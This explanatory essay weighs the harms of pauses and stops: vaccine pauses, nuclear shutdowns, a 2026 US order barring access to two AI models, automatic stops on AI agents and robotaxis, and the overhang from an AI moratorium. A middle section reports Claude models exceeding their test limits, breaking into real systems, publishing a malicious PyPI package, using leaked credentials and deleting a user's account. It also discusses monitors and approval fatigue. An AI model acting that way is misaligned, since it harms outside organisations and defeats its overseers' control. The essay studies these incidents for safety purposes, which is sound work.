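Defenders of the pauses reply that people trust vaccines more when they see regulators act on warnings. Jeff Zients, who coordinated the White House response to Covid-19, said the American pause had helped build confidence in oversight, according to The Week's *U.S. vaccinations started dropping during the Johnson & Johnson pause*. The review on PLOS Blogs argues that a regulator who is less cautious than the public may do more damage in the long run than one who is too cautious. Testing this would require knowing how people would have reacted if vaccinations had continued and they had learned about the deaths later.

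The medical benefit is more concrete. Doctors often treat blood clots with heparin, a blood thinner, but patients with this disorder should not receive it because the disorder resembles a known reaction to the drug. The CDC warned doctors about this on the day the pause began. EAN's *Declining mortality of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* summarizes a study in which the share of patients who died fell significantly over time, perhaps because doctors recognized the disorder earlier and treated it better.

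The CDC could have sent the same warning without stopping vaccinations, so the pause deserves credit only for the extra attention it attracted. It may have attracted a lot, since two thirds of the adults in Salmon and colleagues' second survey had heard of it. But the disorder was so rare that better treatment could not have saved many Americans. Only three of the 15 confirmed patients died. Better treatment probably saved more people in Europe, where far more had received AstraZeneca's vaccine.

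### Japan's reactors

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one after another, and power companies burned more fossil fuel instead. Almost everyone still had electricity, but it cost more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, argue that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused deaths in very cold weather.

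Electricity prices rose most, by as much as 38%, in regions where power companies had relied most on nuclear energy. Neidell and colleagues examined whether cold days became deadlier where prices rose more. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held about 28% of the population. If the rest of the country had the same rate, the total would be about 4,600.

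In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues compared this toll with the accident's. They counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. The comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could not prevent deaths from an accident that had already happened. The shutdown's toll should instead be compared with the deaths from future accidents that it prevented. The abstract of the version published in 2021 omits the comparison with Fukushima.

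The shutdown still looks harmful when its death toll is compared with that of the accidents it might have prevented. At 4,600 deaths in four years, it would have saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have caused an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 14 months. However, an accident close to Tokyo could have been much worse, and in 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had the same weaknesses.

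The government also ran campaigns urging people to save electricity, so higher prices were not the only reason they used less. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. Some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices may therefore have come from the campaigns. But the campaigns were a response to the power shortage, so the deaths they caused also count as harm from the shutdown. Neither estimate includes deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel.

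### Germany's reactors

In March 2011 the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors, and eight of the country's 17 never produced power again. A law passed that summer made those closures permanent and set closing dates for the rest. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied what replaced the lost nuclear power. They used machine learning and hourly records from power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Most of the replacement power came from coal plants and imports. In the 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year. The 2022 published version gives a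 lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and deaths still account for most of the cost.

To prevent more deaths than the estimated 1,100 a year from coal, the reactor closures would have had to avert an accident that killed 10,000 people about every nine years. No plausible estimate of the risk is close to that high, so even if the true toll from coal were a tenth as large, the closures would probably have caused more deaths than they prevented.

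The death toll is less certain than the change in coal use. Nobody can identify the people who died, so Jarvis and his co-authors estimated the number of deaths from the amount of extra pollution and earlier research on how much a given amount raises the risk of dying.

Supporters of the phase-out also object that it encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. The study assumes that renewable power would have grown at the same rate without the closures. If the closures sped up that growth, they also prevented some pollution in later years, and the study's estimate is too high.

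The answer also depends on what would have happened without the 2011 decision. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to closing its reactors, and the government had extended their lives only in late 2010. The 2011 decision removed many years of nuclear power compared with that extension, but it mainly closed the oldest reactors a few years early compared with the 2002 law, under which much of the harm in later years would have happened anyway.

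### Nineteen days without two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two most advanced models from the AI company Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. The department lifted the order on June 30, and access began to return the next day.

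The order cited national security, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained it. Nobody outside the government could tell what danger the pause was supposed to reduce or what would end it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic". The same month, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that, in practice, companies now need a license.

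For most customers, this was closer to a delay than to the loss of something they relied on. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, three days before the order. Few people could have built much that depended on it by then, and most could presumably go back to what they had used the week before.

People who defend software against hackers may have lost more. In April, Anthropic had given selected organizations an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their own systems. Any that had since moved to Mythos 5 lost access to it, while attackers who used other tools could continue. However, Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, so 19 days without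 a Mythos model may have done them little harm.

No public figures show what customers used instead. The order named only two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. One likely substitute was OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models, but on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release them only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warns that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models. Nobody has shown that American customers switched to Chinese models in those weeks, but if they did, the order moved some use to products the US government has less control over.

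Nobody appears to have measured the harm or benefit of the withdrawal, and there is no published count of the security fixes it delayed or the attacks it prevented. A researcher could estimate the delayed fixes by tracking how quickly organizations with access to Mythos 5 fixed known flaws before, during and after the 19 days, and comparing them with similar organizations that had no access. The prevented attacks would be much harder to estimate, because the government has not said which attacks it feared.

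## Automatic stops on deployed AI agents

The June 2026 order switched off two models for all their users. Most stops on AI agents are smaller and halt a single program partway through a job.

In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result and chooses the next action. This loop often runs for hours without a person involved. An automatic stop interrupts it, for example when the agent tries to delete data, reaches a spending limit, sets off a warning from a monitoring program or loses its connection.

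Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can cause problems. The agent may have rewritten half of a file, taken a customer's payment without recording the order, or locked a database that other people need. People may be waiting for the result, and other agents may keep running as if it were about to arrive.

### A migration stopped at step 6 of 10

Suppose an online shop has an agent move its records to a new database:

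1. Back up the old database.
2. Create the new one.
3. Copy the customers.
4. Copy the products.
5. Lock the orders, so that nobody can add or change one.
6. Copy the orders, which takes 20 minutes.
7. Check that the totals match.
8. Point the website at the new database.
9. Unlock the orders.
10. Delete the old database.

Ten minutes into step 6, a monitor detects that the agent is reading an unusual amount of data and stops it. The alarm is false, but the person who reviews alarms needs an hour to clear it. Until someone removes the lock, the shop can't take orders, which costs it $100 a minute. A second agent, which marks parcels as shipped, keeps failing and retrying.

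| Response | What happens | Extra time locked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Everything stays as it is until the review ends | 60 minutes | $6,000 |
| Finish the current step | The agent copies the remaining orders, then waits | 50 minutes | $5,000 |
| Hand over to a person | An engineer on duty takes 20 minutes to work out what the agent has done, then carries on | 20 minutes | $2,000 |
| Roll back | The agent undoes steps 6 and 5 in five minutes and repeats them after the review | 15 minutes | $1,500 |

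Rolling back does the least harm because the shop reopens after five minutes. Finishing the current step hardly helps, because the orders are still locked when it ends. Handing over to a person works only if someone on duty understands the database.

If the same alarm comes between steps 9 and 10, freezing is best. The shop is open and both databases exist, so waiting does almost no harm, while rolling back would lose every order customers placed since step 9.

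A machine or software agent is in a safe stopping state when it can be left idle without causing or worsening harm. This migration has safe stopping states before step 5 and after step 9, but none in between. Engineers can often shorten the unsafe stretch. Here, the agent could copy most of the orders while the shop stays open, and lock the orders only while it copies the last few.

Some actions cannot be exactly reversed. Nobody can unsend an email, and the best remedy for a wrong charge is a refund. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction in which each step has a compensating step written in advance. An agent that plans as it goes has no compensating steps prepared, so it is harder to roll back than ordinary software.

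### The Cruise crash

The best evidence about automatic stops comes from driverless cars. They differ from language models running commands, but both have to find a safe state in the middle of a task.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports by investigators Cruise had hired. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

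The car moved because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was following a safety rule to pull over. Pulling over is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state in which a crash is less likely. Here any movement was dangerous because a person was underneath the car, although a car with a flat tire, for example, is usually safer at the side of the road than in a traffic lane.

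If the Cruise car had waited a few seconds after the impact, it probably would not have dragged the pedestrian. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. It stopped for good after 8.8 seconds because the software had detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He also suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to public criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

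Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, all of which had the faulty software. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the defect might pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman criticizes Cruise for keeping the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

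### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

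Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting at intersections added to the traffic jams. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some unrelated to the traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

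A rise in requests can cause long waits. If 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 40. Hardly any car waits long at 30 requests a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait five minutes. The waiting cars block others, which may then need help too.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. That is just under 4% of 1,593, so the two accounts agree. (The authority also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops instead of cars.) At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Much of the worst harm therefore came from a few stops and would not show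 up in an average stopping time.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo could have paused the service sooner. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Once Waymo suspended the service, it had cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This planned stop had a good stopping state, and it helped to clear up after hundreds of unplanned stops.

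Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Its accounts include no estimate of how many crashes the checks prevented, so it is impossible to work out how the checks affected total harm. But Waymo's decision to cut back on them suggests that it now considers many of them unnecessary.

### When many agents stop at once

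Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each spends 1% of its time stopped, waiting for a review that takes ten minutes. If the stops are independent, about ten agents are waiting at any moment, and the number waiting exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time. Ten reviewers can just about keep up. If all the agents share one trigger, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 stop together 1% of the time. Ten reviewers would then need almost 17 hours to clear them.

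On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that some cars stalled on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police said nobody was injured, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

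凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press commentary published 100 days later, reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Baidu had still not explained the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, a rule that may be reasonable for one car with a bad signal was a poor one for a hundred cars on main roads, whose passengers all depended on a single support service.

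The outage also led to longer pauses. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the country resumed issuing them in July. Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's streets for about four months, then returned in a few outlying districts. A draft national standard, finished in June, would require a car that loses its connection to rely on its own systems instead of remote help.

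Even a good stopping state may not last. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that sat in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. Similarly, a paused software agent's password may expire or its temporary files may disappear.

Stopped agents can also block one another. During the December power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that someone might have to free particular cars before others could move. Two software agents have the same problem if each has locked a file the other needs. An agent that keeps running after its source of information has stopped may act on bad data, much as investors on August 24, 2015, had to trade funds without reliable prices for the shares those funds held.

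Companies still have good reason to stop a whole fleet when one agent has a serious fault, because identical agents have identical faults, as Koopman argued about Cruise. It is better to stop them before the danger arrives. When a storm approached San Francisco in November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Two cars still stalled on flooded streets. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck, though a flood and a power cut are too different to compare directly.

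### What an earlier halt would have saved

Stopping too late can do more harm than stopping at a bad moment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told each model to break into a fictional target, find secret information and assume that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

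Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its test. It reached the real internet at action 30, and by action 69 it had settled on a plan to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. It then spent more than 1,300 actions trying to get an email address and an account, and published the package at around action 1,400. A halt at any point between the plan and the upload would have prevented nearly all the harm to outsiders. The tests lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, there were at least seven hours to stop it.

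The package was on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. Halting the model just after it published the package would have protected the database but left the package on PyPI.

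Claude Opus 4.7 left much less time to intervene. After about 1,816 actions against its intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name. It began downloading users' email addresses 25 actions later and deleted a user's account 70 actions after that. If the actions were evenly spaced, the 25 actions before the downloading began took between 7 and 25 minutes. A person who checked the logs every few hours could have stopped Mythos 5 in time, but probably not Opus 4.7. Only an automatic trigger is reliably fast enough for a case like that.

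An unnecessary halt during a test wastes little more than the time needed to rerun it, so even a trigger that is usually wrong may be worthwhile if it doesn't stop too many runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those more closely and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven test runs. If the first filter had been used to stop agents live, it would have caused more than a million stops for every harmful run. It makes more sense for a broad filter to start a second automatic check, which stops the agent only if it finds a problem.

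Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. That is encouraging, but incidents are easier to catch when the designers already know about them. The monitors' value also depends on how often they stop harmless work. Better isolation would also have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate incident reported by Britain's AI Security Institute.

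### Agents with no way to quit

Two of the four incidents followed a stop that went wrong. In one, the test system automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours but left the agent, an internal research model, running. The agent searched for the missing machine, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into systems unrelated to the test. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. The model tried to stop seven more times, and at one point broke into an outside organization's machine.

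Anthropic replayed the first of these incidents with one change, giving the model a command to end the task without penalty if it had become impossible. The model quit within four turns in every replay that began soon after the target had shut down, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that began later, while the model was testing whether the internet was real. The replays used only one model and one incident, but they suggest that a working way to quit can prevent a lot of harm if the agent has it early enough.

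An instruction to stop is less dependable than a block on the agent's actions. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that the model must not touch any system outside the task. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Systems may also adapt to a trigger they can recognize.

### Approval requests that nobody reads

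Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. This prevents harm only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved hundreds is unlikely to study the next one closely. Hospitals have the same problem. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about unsafe prescriptions.

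Users can catch more of an agent's dangerous actions when it stops to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent sends its user 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each one carefully takes 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a day, so the user starts to skim and catches only 20% of the dangerous ones. If a filter instead shows the user only the 20 riskiest requests, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, the user can read them carefully in ten minutes. The user then catches 90% of the dangerous requests shown, or 72% of all dangerous requests.

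The other 180 requests go through without review, so the filter should never let through an action that could do serious, permanent damage. Another way to reduce requests is to confine the agent to a part of the computer where it can do little harm. Anthropic found that this cut requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code.

### Rules on stopping

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that control critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be made aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. Most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed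 delaying them by up to 16 months for many systems. The shop's migration agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so designers have to define one for each system. A California bill, SB 1047, would have gone slightly further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

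Standards for industrial machines distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, slowing the machine down under control before cutting the power, and stopping it under control with the power still on. An emergency stop must use one of the two methods that cut the power. Resetting the emergency button must not restart the machine, which requires a separate command. Designers of AI agents could adopt similar rules. A stop could block all new actions at once or first give the agent a few minutes to release its locks, and clearing an alarm should not automatically restart the agent.

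### Fitting the stop to the task

These cases support using different triggers for reversible and irreversible actions. Publishing a package, deleting a user's account and deleting the old database are all irreversible. A stop helps only if it comes before such an action, so it makes sense to use a sensitive trigger and accept some false stops.

For reversible actions, it is often better to let the agent continue and undo its mistakes later. Patil and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *GoEX* because people find it much easier to judge the result of an action than a proposal. Lawmakers face the same choice between a waiting period and a right to cancel. But an action may be reversible only for a while. Once the shop has taken new orders in step 9, going back to the old database can lose those orders.

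Restarting an agent needs as much testing as stopping it. Files may have changed during the pause, and the agent may have lost some information. During the Mythos 5 test, the software twice condensed the model's record of the session to save space. Anthropic later took copies of the model from different points in the session and asked them whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility rose from almost zero just before the second condensation to about 40% just after it. An agent that resumes from a summary after a pause could also behave differently, for better or worse.

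New information can also disrupt a task already under way. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems. When they changed a problem late in the model's reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. They tested short problems, not agents that had waited an hour for a reviewer, so the size of the drop may differ for paused agents. The result is still a good reason to have an agent check the current state of its work before it acts again.

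A company can test all this cheaply by running the task on copies of its data, stopping the agent at every step and restarting it. The testers should check that the agent has released its locks, that no customer has paid twice and that other agents kept working correctly during the gap. For the shop's migration, this test would probably lead to a simple rule. If a stop comes during steps 5 to 8, the agent rolls back and unlocks the orders. At any other point it waits, and it never begins step 10 without a person's approval.

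## What builds up while AI development is stopped

A moratorium on AI development would leave existing models running but stop companies from training stronger ones. Engineers could still design faster chips, and researchers could still find better ways to train models. When the moratorium ended, companies could use all these improvements at once. This unused potential, called an overhang, could make the first models after the pause much stronger than the last ones before it, which would leave less time to find and fix their faults.

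### The size of the jump

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Better chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. With the same budget, a company whose chips do twice as many operations per dollar and whose algorithms need half as many operations can train as if it had four times the computing power.

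If chips improve *h* times a year and methods *a* times a year, a pause of *T* years leaves a jump of

*h*ᵀ × *a*ˢᵀ

where *s* is how fast research on methods continues during the pause. It is 1 at the usual speed, 0 if research stops, and ½ if methods improve in two years as much as they normally would in one.

For chips, growth of 1.4 times a year is a reasonable, if slightly high, assumption. The computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.32 times a year.

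Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then measured how much capability extra computing power adds, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in one way at several sizes. They credited the rest of the progress to better methods.

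Their scale also shows how much a jump matters. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and multiplying computing power by *F* added about 0.168 × ln(*F*) units. The gain that better methods don't explain implies that companies also increased the computing power of their largest training runs about 4.5 times a year, mostly by spending more. For a two-year pause, this gives:

| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective computing power | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
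|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 2 times | 2.5 months |
| Better chips, and methods at half speed | 12 times | 9 months |
| Better chips, and methods at full speed | 71 times | 16 months |
| Methods at full speed, and computing power for training grows as usual | 730 times | 24 months |

The last row describes companies that keep building data centers to run their existing models, then switch them to training when the moratorium ends.

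Effective computing power normally grows about 27-fold a year (4.5 × 6), or about fivefold in six months. If a two-year pause froze everything except chip design, the jump at the end would be smaller than companies' usual progress in six months. A 71-fold jump is much larger than that, and it depends almost entirely on research continuing during the pause.

The estimate of six times a year is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range is 1 to 50, so the third row could be anything from 2 to 4,900 times. The range is much narrower when measured in capability, at about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year from better methods alone. The highest multiples come from the models that gained the least from extra computing power, so each doubling adds less capability for them.

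### Chips or methods

The original worry was mostly about hardware. Some opponents of a pause calculated that, at the historical rate, chips would be 16 times better after ten years, and that companies would suddenly be able to use them all for training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 16-fold improvement equals only about ten months of ordinary progress. That estimate doesn't count the use of cheaper chips to run more copies of a model or let it work on a problem for longer.

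Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training record in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. This evidence also weakens the hardware version of the overhang argument and strengthens the version about methods. An overhang in methods is harder to prevent, because inspectors can't count researchers' ideas the way they can count chips.

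Research on methods may even speed up during a pause. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In November, AP (2026) reported that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

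OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, two years of the old progress takes under four months. But these figures measure loss on OpenAI's own code, and Radar Digital notes that improvement on capability tests has not sped up as much. Six times a year may still be too low for 2026, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

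### What the moratorium covers

A moratorium that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of 2026's Claude models. Companies would have kept using their new methods, so little overhang would have built up, but the moratorium would also have prevented little harm. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators set their oversight threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

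In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting the results of training instead of the number of operations. AI companies would use pretraining loss as a shared measure, agree on limits based on it and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A better training method can't get around such a limit, because the loss reflects the quality of the method as well as the number of operations.

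But it can leave companies free to improve models after pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a bigger example from OpenAI, whose GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks. One is that companies might push reinforcement learning harder, which has safety problems of its own.

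Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar work could turn today's models into better AI researchers than any human, and that those models could then build still smarter systems despite the limit on pretraining. They also warn that companies would have good reason to keep looking for pretraining methods they were not yet allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover therefore want limits on research into pretraining methods as well as on large training runs.

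A rule that pauses AI development would have to cover data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If large models behave the same way, banning new model designs while letting companies keep collecting and filtering text would allow most of this progress to continue. It is far from certain that they do, because the study's training runs were about a million times smaller than those of leading models.

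Some methods also work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times more efficient and large ones four times more efficient. Researchers working under a size limit would probably overlook some methods like this. They would keep others without knowing how good they were, so part of the overhang could stay hidden until somebody trained a large model. Davidson asks a different question, whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, and guesses that scale has only a small effect there.

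### Other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should have leapt ahead after wars or bans held them back. AI Impacts, a research group, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for this pattern and found no good example.

The closest example of a pause followed by rapid catch-up was the world land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when factories turned to war work, and made little progress until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years. It did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but technical problems with their designs caused the slowdowns.

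This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because only a technology that somebody stopped from outside and later released can show an overhang, and hardly any of the technologies in the graphs qualify. Alcohol does, because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933, but AI Impacts could not find figures for what it cost to make before and after. The land speed record did partly catch up after its pause. The search therefore shows that pauses of this kind are rare, but provides much less evidence about what happens after one.

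AI Impacts also suggests why overhangs might be uncommon, and these reasons are more convincing than the graphs. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the suspension a year later were still stricter than the earlier rules. Investors and students move to other fields during a long ban. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which for AI means advanced chips.

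A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that the pace of most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, but AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI development. The land speed record fits this reply, because car builders were waiting for an engine that others were developing.

Kaplan's figures suggest that methods have mattered more than chips, which counts against the reply. But they also make the historical comparison less reassuring. The war presumably stopped most work on record-breaking cars, whereas a moratorium on large training runs could leave thousands of AI researchers still working.

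### A smaller benefit or a net harm

Even the largest jump in the table only makes up the two years that companies missed, so it leaves models no stronger than they would have been without a pause. They would end up stronger only if something made later work faster than usual, for example if a war ended the moratorium and governments then spent far more on AI.

Researchers call a very sudden rise in AI capability a fast takeoff. When models improve in small steps, people can study each model, correct its faults and use it to help test the next. After a large jump, the first serious fault might appear in a system too powerful to correct. Some opponents of a pause believe that nearly all the risk of catastrophe comes from such jumps, so they would accept faster overall progress to avoid them.

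The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that people often confuse the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful with the claim that it makes a pause harmful. The second claim also requires that researchers learn most of what matters from models close to the dangerous level, and that the catch-up is so fast that they get less time with those models than they would have without a pause.

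Both could hold in a hypothetical case. Suppose models gain two points of capability a year and become dangerous at 10 points, and researchers learn most from models between 8 and 10. Companies pause for two years, then instantly regain 65% of the four points they missed, as in the 71-fold case.

| | No pause | Pause at 4 points | Pause at 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with models below 8 points | 4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
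| Years with models between 8 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Years until models become dangerous | 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Both pauses delay the danger by about eight months. The early pause doesn't reduce researchers' time with the most useful models, while the late one cuts it from a year to about ten weeks. But the late pause also gives them 18 more months with weaker models, so they learn less overall only if they learn nearly twice as much per year with the stronger models as with the weaker ones. If the catch-up takes a year instead of happening at once, they get about five months with the stronger models, and that ratio rises to three.

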